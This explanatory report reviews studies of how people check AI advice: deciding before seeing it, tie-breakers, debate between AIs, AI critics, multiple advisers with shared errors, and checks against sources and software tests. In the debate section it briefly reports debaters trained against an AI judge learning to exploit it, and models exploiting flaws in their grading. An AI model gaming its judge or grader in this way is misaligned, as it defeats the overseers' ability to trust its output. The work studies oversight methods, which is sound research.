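Deciding first made no reliable difference to overall accuracy, but people did worse on the pairs that the AI got wrong. Kokje and colleagues attribute this to shared errors. On 26% of those pairs, people's first answer was also wrong, so they received no warning. Shared errors can't fully explain the loss, because people would presumably have got many of the same pairs wrong if they had seen the AI's answer from the start. The rest of the loss came from people who had been right, about 16% of whom changed their answer when the AI contradicted them.

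Changing was often sensible. When the AI's answer appeared, it was right about 64% of the time, because a disagreement with an accurate AI usually means that the person has made the error. A disagreement shows that one of the two is wrong without showing which. (Each person saw only three of the AI's errors in each condition, so the catch rates are rough.)

People need more evidence to settle a disagreement, and the loan experiment suggests that talking with the AI is a poor way to get it.

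### Deciding, then comparing

Listing the differences between a person's answer and the AI's might help the person see what they need to resolve. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 US physicians who had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to show which diagnoses came from the physician, the AI or both, and to criticise each one. One group saw the AI's analysis from the start. The other group first recorded their own answers, using their usual reference sources, and then gave them to the AI along with the case.

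Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for them and the proposed next steps. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first averaged 85%. Those who decided first averaged 75% before they consulted the AI and 82% afterward. The three-point difference between the groups could be due to chance. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps alone.

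Deciding first therefore had no advantage in this trial. But the AI averaged 87% on its own, so a procedure that led physicians to follow it more closely would have raised their scores. Everett and colleagues planted no errors and didn't report a catch rate, but they found that in 8% of cases, physicians who had decided first scored lower on the final diagnosis and next steps after consulting the AI.

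The order also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the physician went first and 3% of those where the AI went first, even though the researchers had told the AI to disregard the physician's answers. If the AI partly copies the physician, its agreement is weak evidence that the physician is right, and a disagreement that would have warned the physician of a mistake may never appear. Software could prevent this by having the AI answer from the case alone before it receives the physician's view.

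### Separate judgements with a tie-breaker

In the third version, which Berger and colleagues call the hybrid confirmation tree, one person and the AI judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides the case without seeing the AI's advice.

Berger and colleagues compared this method with ordinary AI advice in the ten datasets mentioned earlier, which contain over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks ranged from classifying growths seen during colonoscopies to predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. Separate judgements were more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27).

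The researchers calculated the tie-breaking results from existing data, combining every possible pair of answers that people had given without AI with the AI's answer, so nobody in these studies worked as a tie-breaker. A real tie-breaker would probably know that the case was disputed and might study it more carefully. In six of the ten datasets, the people receiving ordinary advice had already judged the same cases without it, so much of the comparison is between separate judgements and some form of deciding first and then revising.

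The method did better because it made more use of the AI's right answers. When the AI was right and the first person was wrong, tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time, compared with 34% for people who received its advice. Across all cases where the AI was right, separate judgements were about 10 percentage points more accurate than ordinary advice.

When the AI was wrong, the method was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice and about 17 points less accurate than one person working without AI. Tie-breakers rejected the wrong answer in 47% of disagreements, compared with 80% for people who received advice. The method was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

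The gap between 47% and 80% arises partly because the two groups had different tasks. There were only two possible answers, so a person who disagreed with a wrong AI was already right and could keep their answer. Under the tree, a different person, the tie-breaker, had to find the right answer from scratch. Tie-breakers often got these cases wrong because the cases that misled the AI also tended to mislead people.

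### How a method can be more accurate and catch fewer errors

A formula from Berger and colleagues shows how overall accuracy and the catch rate come apart. Let *h* be the chance that a person answers a yes-or-no question correctly and *a* the chance that the AI does. If their errors are unrelated, the final answer is right in three situations: the AI and the first person are both right, the AI and the tie-breaker are right but the first person is wrong, or the AI is wrong but both people are right. Adding these gives:

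chance of a right answer = ah + a(1 − h)h + (1 − a)h²

If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, the method's accuracy is 0.72 + 0.144 + 0.064 = 0.928, or 92.8%, which is higher than that of either the people or the AI alone.

When the AI is wrong, the final answer is right only if both people are right, which has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8). One person working without the AI would get 80% of those cases right. The table compares the alternatives. Its row on ordinary advice uses the rates at which people in the ten datasets accepted right and wrong advice.

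| Who decides | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The AI alone | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| One person with the AI's advice | 86.8% | 64% | 84.5% |
| A majority of three people | 89.6% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Separate judgements with a tie-breaker | 96% | 64% | 92.8% |

Out of 1,000 cases, the AI is right in 900 and wrong in 100. The tree gets 144 more of the 900 right than one person alone does, but 16 fewer of the 100. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would see it rise by almost 13 percentage points and would not notice that more of the AI's errors were getting through.

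That exchange makes sense if all errors do equal harm. The tree's catch rate of 64% is 16 times its false rejection rate of 4%, well above the ratio of 9 that a check needs when one answer in ten is wrong. But if the AI's errors are dangerous, such as overdoses, and the people's errors are mostly harmless delays, a method that catches fewer overdoses may do more harm even though it gives more right answers.

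In the table, ordinary advice and the tree do equally well on the AI's errors, but in the datasets the tree did worse. The difference comes from the table's assumption that people's errors are unrelated to the AI's, so a tie-breaker is as likely to be right about a case the AI got wrong as about any other. If tie-breakers were right about only 47% of the AI's errors, as in the ten datasets, the tree's accuracy on those errors would fall from 64% to about 38%. Its overall accuracy would fall to about 90%, no better than the AI alone.

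Even when errors are unrelated, the tree is more accurate than the AI alone only while the AI's accuracy is below about 94%, assuming people are right 80% of the time. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the tree is right less than 96% of the time, because tie-breakers overturn more of the AI's right answers than its wrong ones. If the AI is less accurate than the people, a majority vote of three people is more accurate than the tree.

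Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *The hybrid confirmation tree* when they varied the accuracy of both the people and the AI. The method was most likely to beat both the AI alone and a majority of three people when the AI was slightly more accurate than the people and the two tended to make different errors.

### Tie-breakers in breast screening

In England's national breast screening programme, two people normally read each mammogram, and further readers, called arbitrators, settle disagreements. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second reader's past decisions with an AI's for 45,602 women and had pairs of readers arbitrate the cases that needed it. The decisions didn't affect the women's care, and the researchers already knew who had developed cancer over the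 following 39 months.

After arbitration, one person and the AI together identified 49.2% of the cancers, compared with 48.0% for two people. Both figures are low because the total includes cancers that doctors found only later. The person and the AI recalled 3.2% of the women without cancer for further tests, and the two people recalled 3.5%.

Arbitration removed most of the false alarms but also many correct flags. Before arbitration, the person or the AI had flagged about a third of the cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next one. Afterwards, only 8% to 9% were still flagged. In all, arbitrators overruled the AI in the cases of 93 women who did have cancer.

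They had some reason to do so. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of the women, and the AI had failed to mark it correctly in 36 of them. An arbitrator who looked where the AI had pointed would have found no cancer there. But in 24 of the 84, the AI had marked the cancer and nothing else. Some early cancers may be too faint for people to recognise, which would leave an arbitrator with no good way to confirm them.

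Unlike the tie-breakers in Berger and colleagues' calculations, these arbitrators knew what the AI had marked and discussed each case in pairs. Still, in both studies, the tie-breaker's skill limited what the method could achieve. In Berger and colleagues' data, the method was 6 to 17 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the tie-breakers came from the best-performing third of people, depending on how good the first person was. It was 1 to 3 points less accurate when they came from the worst-performing third.

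### What deciding first costs

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who decided before seeing the AI's analysis took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw it from the start. This difference could be due to chance, but among physicians who followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds and statistically significant.

Separate judgements also require a second person whenever the first person and the AI disagree. In the ten datasets, colonoscopy experts disagreed with the AI in 20% of cases, and people trying to spot fake hotel reviews disagreed with it in 49%. That would be a lot of extra work for a clinic where one doctor now approves the AI's drafts. A hospital could limit staffing costs by having junior staff make most of the first judgements and saving its best diagnosticians for the disputed cases.

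The method can save time where two people already judge every case. With the AI as second reader, Warren and colleagues counted 53% more arbitrations but estimated that total reading time would fall by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) similarly reports 60% more arbitration readings and 32% less reading time.

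For a drafted message, a clinic could ask the doctor to judge only the most important point. For example, the doctor could enter a dose before seeing the draft, and the software would compare that dose with the draft's. This would take far less time than writing the whole reply, but it wouldn't help with a problem the doctor hadn't considered, such as a symptom that needs urgent care.

### When people have no answer, or the same wrong one

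Deciding first does little for people who can't do the task. When people judged on their own whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 51% of the time, barely better than chance, while the AI was right 87% of the time. With those figures, the tree's accuracy under the formula is about 69%, because the tie-breakers are nearly guessing. When the researchers behind that dataset showed people the AI's answer and told them how accurate it was, they did about 6 points better than Berger and colleagues calculated for the tree. Similarly, if the patient with weak kidneys guessed a dose before hearing the doctor's, the two would often disagree, but few of those disagreements would indicate an error.

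Expertise doesn't remove the problem if experts and the AI make mistakes on the same cases. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) analysed how 22 endoscopists judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, with and without an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 154 of the decisions they analysed. In 84 of these, the endoscopist's judgement without the AI was wrong too, so comparing the answers would not have revealed the AI's mistake.

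In the other 70 cases, the endoscopist was right without the AI, but in 20 of them switched to the wrong answer. If the endoscopists had kept their answers in all 70, more than half of the AI's errors would still have gone uncorrected. Training people to trust their own judgement can't fix errors that both they and the AI make.

People and the AI are more likely to make different errors if they use different information. A doctor who examines the patient and asks about past illnesses may learn something that the AI never received. But if the doctor, the AI and the tie-breaker all use a chart that wrongly lists the patient's kidneys as healthy, they can separately arrive at the same wrong dose of 10 mg.

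## Opposing arguments and second advisers

A person who can't work out an answer may still be able to choose between two, so researchers have tried several ways of adding an opposing argument or a second adviser. The table shows how each one applies to the patient with weak kidneys, who needs 5 mg, not 10.

| Method | What the doctor sees | What has to be true for it to expose the error |
|---|---|---|
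| Arguments for both answers | One AI's case for 10 mg and its case for 5 mg | The right dose is one of the two, and the doctor can recognise or check the better argument |
| Debate | Two AIs arguing for different doses and replying to each other | The AI arguing for 5 mg can find the flaw in the case for 10, and the doctor can see that it is a flaw |
| AI critic | The recommendation and a list of its faults | The critic notices the kidney problem, and the doctor can tell it from false alarms |
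| Second opinion | Another AI's recommendation | The second AI doesn't make the same error, and the doctor has a way to settle the disagreement |

A second adviser, like a single AI's explanation, helps the doctor most if it points to something they can look up, such as the patient's blood results.

### Arguments for both answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. People first guessed, then questioned an older OpenAI model for as long as they liked, then answered again. They couldn't use any other source. The researchers had already asked the model every question directly, and they gave each person three questions it had answered correctly and one it had answered wrongly. They told people that the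 model was right most of the time but not always, and suggested ways to test it, such as restarting the conversation to see if it contradicted itself.

Before the conversation, half the participants also read two arguments from the AI, one for each answer. The arguments were meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

People's accuracy rose from 55% before they talked to the AI to 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by accepting the AI's direct answer every time. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A possible £6 bonus, which half of the participants knew about, made no clear difference either.

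The arguments seemed to help on the questions that the AI got wrong, where people who had read them were more accurate (p < 0.001). The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and each person had only one such question. The arguments also made people less inclined to follow the AI. On average, the conversation multiplied the odds that people gave to the AI's answer by about three if they had read the arguments and about five if they hadn't. Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy on the questions that the AI got right, which might have appeared if people had simply become warier. But a planned test of whether the arguments made people respond more differently to right and wrong answers found no clear effect.

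In all, people ended up with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's direct answer was wrong, a catch rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy implies that they rejected about 18% of its right answers, so the catch rate was about twice the false rejection rate. When an adviser is wrong a quarter of the time, the catch rate has to be more than three times the false rejection rate for checking to improve accuracy.

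Even the 37.5% figure overstates how often people caught the AI's errors. In 20 of the 72 cases, the AI switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the person had no error to catch. Another 12 were flukes, including four in which people seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant. In the remaining 40, people got the AI to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or did both, which works only if the AI is inconsistent.

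### Why an earlier result looked better

In a more encouraging 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. The researchers suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on questions of factual knowledge, people who sent more messages did worse. Conversations that led to right answers contained an average of 4.5 messages from the person, compared with 5.6 for those that led to wrong answers. The gap was wider in a repeat of the experiment, at 3.6 and 5.8. On questions about a long text, the length of the conversation made no difference to how well people did.

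Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people used a simple rule: answer if you know, and otherwise accept what the AI says. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and the AI gets 75% right, whether or not the person knows them. The rule gives an accuracy of 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 85%, better than either could manage alone, although the person has never found a flaw in anything the AI told them. The benefit shrinks as AI systems come to know most of what people know. (The reanalysis can't show that asking questions did harm, because people presumably asked more when a question was harder.)

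### Showing the AI's top two answers

An AI can also offer its two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on questions ranging from general knowledge to spotting deception. The study used the questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident, since human help seemed most likely to be useful there.

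On 122 of these questions, people were right 28.4% of the time without help and 38.3% of the time when they saw the two answers. The AI alone scored 37.7%, so people with help did about as well as they would have by copying its first choice. Seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI's first choice was right. The gain was only 5.3 points when that choice was wrong, and could be due to chance.

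People tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the first was wrong and the second was right, which is when the second should have helped most. On tedious tasks, they also used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it. A second answer can't help if it is also wrong, which is more likely when a question has many possible answers.

Xu and colleagues also measured how much people could improve on the AI. People working without AI were right when the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the full set of questions. The AI's stated confidence didn't identify those questions well, so the best rule for choosing between the person's answer and the AI's answer raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%.

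### Debate between two AIs

In a debate, the AI arguing for 10 mg has to answer objections from the AI arguing for 5 mg. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a form of scalable oversight. A person who could not find the right answer alone might still recognise it after hearing the argument, if lies are harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half of the time.

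*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the mixed results of debate studies up to 2024. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates of this kind also helped weaker AI models acting as judges. But Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the debaters had no extra text, AI judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered directly.

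A single persuasive adviser can make people's judgments less accurate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one AI. When the single AI contradicted their first opinion, their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. It fell most, from 65.5% to 52.6%, among people who started with mainstream scientific views.

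Carro and colleagues ran new experiments with 507 people. The questions concerned ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic airliners. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of two statements in three turns of up to 100 words. People chose which statement they believed both before and after reading the debate. About half started with a false belief about the general topic.

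| What people used | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| One AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, then a group vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three gains from debate are statistically significant, but the small loss with a single AI is not. The researchers calculated the votes afterwards from people's individual answers. When groups actually discussed a debate, the discussion added nothing to what people had gained from reading it.

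The debate group started below 50%, though, so a debate that only made people doubt themselves and pick at random would have raised their score to about 50%. They scored nine points higher at the end than the people who heard one AI, but judging by the percentages, the groups had only about 90 and 80 members, so that gap could be due to chance.

The single adviser was also an easy baseline to beat, because it was designed to be wrong half of the time. If an AI normally gets 90% of such questions right, people who accept its answers will score 90%, far more than anybody scored after a debate. Recchia and colleagues argue that new methods should have to beat an AI that chooses its own answer. In 2025 they knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any method had done so. Supporters of debate are often thinking of a different case, in which accepting the AI's answer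 is unsafe because nobody knows how accurate it is or whether it is trying to mislead.

Debate helped AI judges less than it helped people. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, but most of the other models that Carro and colleagues tested without planting a belief in them showed no reliable gain. Developers also use debate to train models, with an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues in which such training made models less likely to exploit flaws in their grading, and another by Wells and colleagues in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

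Debate also requires at least one debater to know the relevant fact. If both debaters are copies of a model that never learned about the drug and kidneys, the copy assigned to defend 5 mg has no good argument. The doctor would probably find the case for 10 mg more convincing, and might be more confident in it because they had heard the other side.

### An AI critic

A critic reads the advice and lists what is wrong with it, without having to propose another answer. This suits long pieces of work where there are more than two possible answers.

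A critic may also list faults that aren't there. Suppose 10% of drafted messages are wrong, and a critic flags 60% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 messages, it flags 60 that are wrong and 180 that are right, so three flags in four are false alarms. The doctor has to judge each flag, which may take as much knowledge as judging the message. The critic also misses 40 wrong messages, which the doctor may then read less carefully.

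Scientific publishing has some experience with AI critics, but the evidence is mostly opinions and examples. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26. People credited the AI reviews with finding technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed, but complained that the reviews were too long, dwelt on trivial points and sometimes misread the paper. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from Nature and related journals. In one case, the AI found that a paper had put numbers in the wrong order and so reported a physiologically impossible value. Such an error is ideal for a critic to report because anyone who knows the subject can confirm it at a glance.

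A critic may also steer people by choosing which faults to list. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small study in which four people used the same AI critique to rate a paper that a machine learning conference had already reviewed. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With only one critique and four people, the narrower spread could be chance, but it would also be expected if everyone relied on the same list. If they did, the four ratings are closer to one opinion than to four independent ones.

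### Asking more than one AI

The simplest second adviser is another AI that answers the same question. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave people advice from one, three or five AI models, each correct in 70% of cases. People predicted whether somebody earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether one speed dater would want to see another again. They made their own prediction first and could change it after seeing the advice.

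Three advisers were better than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, for example, accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. Five advisers were not reliably better than one on any task.

The next table shows how often people ended up with the right answer when they had three advisers and disagreed with the majority at first.

| Task | Kept their right answer when all three AIs were wrong | Kept their right answer when two were wrong | Switched to the right answer when all three AIs were right | Switched to the right answer when two were right |
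|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

One dissenting AI made people far more likely to resist the majority's advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. It made them warier of the advice without clearly making them better at judging it. When people had disagreed with the majority, their final accuracy was no higher with a dissenter, and on incomes it was slightly lower (51%, compared with 57% without one).

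Advisers may also be more likely to disagree in cases where the error is easier to see anyway. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, the model's verdict based on photographs sometimes differed from its verdict based on specifications. People overrode 46% of its wrong overall verdicts when the two differed and 38% when they agreed, even without seeing the separate verdicts. The experiment included too few cars to rule out chance.

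### When advisers make the same error

Agreement between two advisers is good evidence only if they tend to make different errors. Suppose two AIs each choose between a 5 mg and a 10 mg dose for 1,000 patients, and each is wrong about 100 of them. If their errors are independent, they agree on the wrong dose for about 10 patients. If they learned from similar data, and the second AI is therefore wrong about half of the patients the first gets wrong, they agree on the wrong dose for about 50.

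| Out of 1,000 patients | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both AIs right | 810 | 850 |
| The AIs disagree | 180 | 100 |
| Both AIs wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Chance that the dose is right when they agree | 98.8% | 94.4% |
| First AI's errors that the second reveals | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |

When the two AI advisers share errors, they agree more often and look more reliable, but they are wrong together five times as often. A doctor who sees only the two answers can't tell which column applies. In both columns, each adviser is right in half the disagreements.

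Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the general formula for independent advisers. If each of *K* advisers is right with probability *p* on a question with two possible answers, and all of them agree, then:

chance that they are right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᴷ)

When two advisers who are each right 90% of the time agree, their answer is right 98.8% of the time, as in the table. When three agree, it is right 99.9% of the time. If the advisers split, only the margin between the two sides matters. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority answer in an 8 to 6 vote is right 84.5% of the time, the same as when two such advisers agree.

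Shared errors can reverse the benefit of adding advisers. Suppose 5% of cases mislead every AI, and their errors are independent in the rest, so that each AI is still right 90% of the time overall. When three advisers all agree, they are right about 94% of the time, but when twenty all agree, they are right only about 87% of the time. With twenty advisers, at least one will usually be wrong on an ordinary case, so a larger share of unanimous answers comes from the cases that mislead them all. Sasahara and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this effect the "paradox of unanimity".

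Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when different companies built them, which suggests the problem won't disappear as AI improves.

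The same study shows why one AI may be a poor critic of another. Kim, Garg and colleagues had a model grade other models' answers by comparing them with its own. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted any wrong answer that it would also have given.

Forecasting shows a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models on 568 questions about future events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. For human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

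A vote among models is less useful when they make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. If the models' errors had been independent, all 15 would have been right on about 1% of the questions. They were all right on 31%, because some questions were easy for every model. On the harder questions, the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

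The majority's answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but counting votes couldn't show which one. For many of the questions, a lawyer could have found out which model was right by reading the statute.

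## Checking advice against sources, tests and proofs

The most direct way to check whether advice is correct is to compare it with something the adviser didn't produce, although wrong advice can still pass. For example, two doctors and two AIs can all agree on the wrong dose, especially if they rely on the same chart, but a dosing table and a fresh blood test don't depend on any of them.

| Check | What the checker compares | What a pass establishes | How wrong advice can still pass |
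|---|---|---|---|
| Cited source | A claim and the passage cited for it | The source supports the claim | The source is wrong, out of date or contradicted by better ones |
| Database | A name, number or citation and the official record | The item exists and its details match | The record is wrong, or the item has no bearing on the point |
| Software test | A program's output and the right output, for chosen inputs | The program works for those inputs | It fails on inputs that nobody tried |
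| Measured outcome | What the adviser predicted and what happened | The prediction came true this time | It came true by luck, or the harm was to something nobody measured |
| Formal proof | Each step of the proof and the rules of logic | The formal statement follows from the axioms | The formal statement doesn't say what people meant |

### Looking up what the adviser cites

Lawyers in several countries have given courts documents citing cases that an AI had made up. Looking up each case in a legal database would have revealed this within minutes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) cites a public list of legal cases involving AI fabrications, with 1,434 entries by May 2026. But a database search shows only that a case exists, so someone has to read the judgment to check that the judge decided what the AI says.

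There is little evidence on how often people make such checks. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed research relevant to AI advisers that organisations provide, such as an airline's chatbot. Nearly all of the 18 studies they list measured whether people relied on the AI, but by their classification only six examined whether people checked its answers. Few studies examine organisations' own advisers in real use.

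The review also distinguishes trying to check an answer from succeeding. A customer who opens an airline's refund policy and misreads it has tried to check but still has the wrong answer. Many customers presumably don't try. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

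General warnings seem to do little. In one trial that Blanchard and colleagues describe, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. But telling people where a system tends to fail helped them find errors in three kinds of task.

Putting the evidence on the same screen may also help. In Kim and colleagues' experiment on factual questions, people clicked on the AI's sources only 22% to 28% of the time. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) removed the need to follow a link. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI's verdict of true or false. Beside the verdict, people could click to view two documents that the AI had used. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. About two-thirds also saw a written explanation.

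This time, 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. They used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well they told right verdicts from wrong ones) of about 1. Explanations made no reliable difference to these choices, but they reduced checking. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one.

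The results are encouraging, but everyone had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped. Asking for more was also an easy choice, because nobody had to carry out the research.

One of the claims was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without producing as much energy as it took to build. One document gave the original quotation, which said this only of badly placed windmills and added that one on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. The shortened quotation alone would have seemed to support the claim.

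Whoever picks the documents has a lot of influence over the result. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues warn that an AI could mislead people by quoting selectively, particularly from long documents. In their study, they removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

### When the answer steers the search

People can avoid relying on the AI's choice of documents by searching for their own, but the AI's answer can still influence what they look for and how they read it. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 hard questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, people gave their view, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave their view again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final view.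 As in the first experiment, they knew that the AI was usually right, and its accuracy was 75%.

On average, the research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less than when it was right. Offering the later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this.

Half of the participants also received an AI-written list of points to research. They scored 73%, and those without the list scored 74%. If everyone took the suggested 20 minutes per question, the group spent about 1,700 hours on research. The group was still no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. The list may have failed because it was poor. Experts judged only about 40% of its points likely to help.

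Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost all of the 106. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but this is the pattern one would expect if the AI's answers moved both good and bad researchers' scores towards the AI's own accuracy.

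Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they confirmed any part of it. One question asked which of two Lojban sentences was the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The AI correctly noted that both began with the words for "At the funeral, I", and its research list included checking those words. Someone who looked them up would have confirmed one of the AI's claims but learned nothing about which translation was better. For that, they needed to look up the one word that differed between the sentences.

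The wording of a search can also favour the answer it is meant to test. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tend to look for what they would expect to find if they were right. Someone who thinks caffeine is harmful may search for "caffeine health risks" instead of "caffeine health effects", and will mostly find pages about risks.

Searching online to evaluate a false news article can also make people more likely to believe it, according to five studies by Aslett and colleagues described in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025). A closer analysis of the data suggested that how people searched mattered more than whether they searched. The quality of the results depended on which part of the article people used for their first search and how they reworded the search afterwards.

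If the patient with weak kidneys searches for the drug's name and "10 mg twice a day", the results will probably confirm that this is the usual dose. A search for "lower dose weak kidneys" would find the exception, but a patient who knew to type that would have little need to search. "Who should take a lower dose?" is a better search because it doesn't assume that the advice is right and doesn't require the patient to know why it might be wrong.

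### What software tests miss

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the correct one. Computers can rerun thousands of tests in minutes, and the results don't depend on how good the code looks.

Suppose a hospital asks an AI to write a program that recommends 10 mg if a patient's kidney filtration rate is 50 or above and 5 mg if it is lower. The program gives the right answer in tests with rates of 60, 82 and 95, but a program that recommended 10 mg for everybody would pass the same tests. Adding a test with a rate of 38 would expose that error, but a program that gave the wrong dose at exactly 50 could still pass.

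Programmers' tests have gaps like this too. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 real problems from open-source software, each with tests that people have screened for fairness. AI agents try to solve them by writing patches, or changes to the code. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a project that added stronger tests. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that, across 39 agents, the stronger tests rejected 2,682 (18.6%) of the 14,446 patches that had passed the original tests.

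*SWE-ABS* examined 100 of the rejected patches. In 47, the program's logic was wrong, but the original tests did not cover the situations where this mattered. Another 35 handled the main case but missed less common ones.

Some of the rejected patches may have been acceptable, because the stronger tests were based on the official solution and could check for details that the problem didn't mention. Shen and colleagues rechecked 90 patches for Django, a tool for building websites. Of the 60 that had failed the stronger tests, they reclassified eight as correct, some of which had failed over trivial details such as the wording of a message. Of the 30 that had passed both sets of tests, three were wrong because they failed on inputs that the tests hadn't covered. They finally counted 55 patches as wrong, but for 32 of these, the problem may not have required what the failed test checked.

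Companies also use AI reviewers to catch what the tests miss. Shen and colleagues had three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review the 90 patches at three levels of effort. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests. More effort helped, but every combination of model and effort accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. The Haiku model at its lowest effort accepted 78%.

Over all 810 reviews, the models rejected 41% of the wrong patches and 8.6% of the right ones, a ratio of 4.8. About one in six of the Django patches that pass the original tests fail the stronger tests. At that error rate, the ratio must exceed about 5 for a check to do more good than harm, if accepting a wrong patch is as bad as rejecting a right one. An average reviewer from this study would therefore do about as much good as harm if its rejections were final.

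Measured outcomes have similar gaps. Suppose the patient takes 10 mg twice a day for a month and their blood pressure falls to a healthy level. The treatment seems to have worked, but an overdose may well lower blood pressure effectively. If the dose also causes harm that the clinic doesn't measure, the result won't reveal it. The patient also had to take the wrong dose for a month before the doctor could make the comparison.

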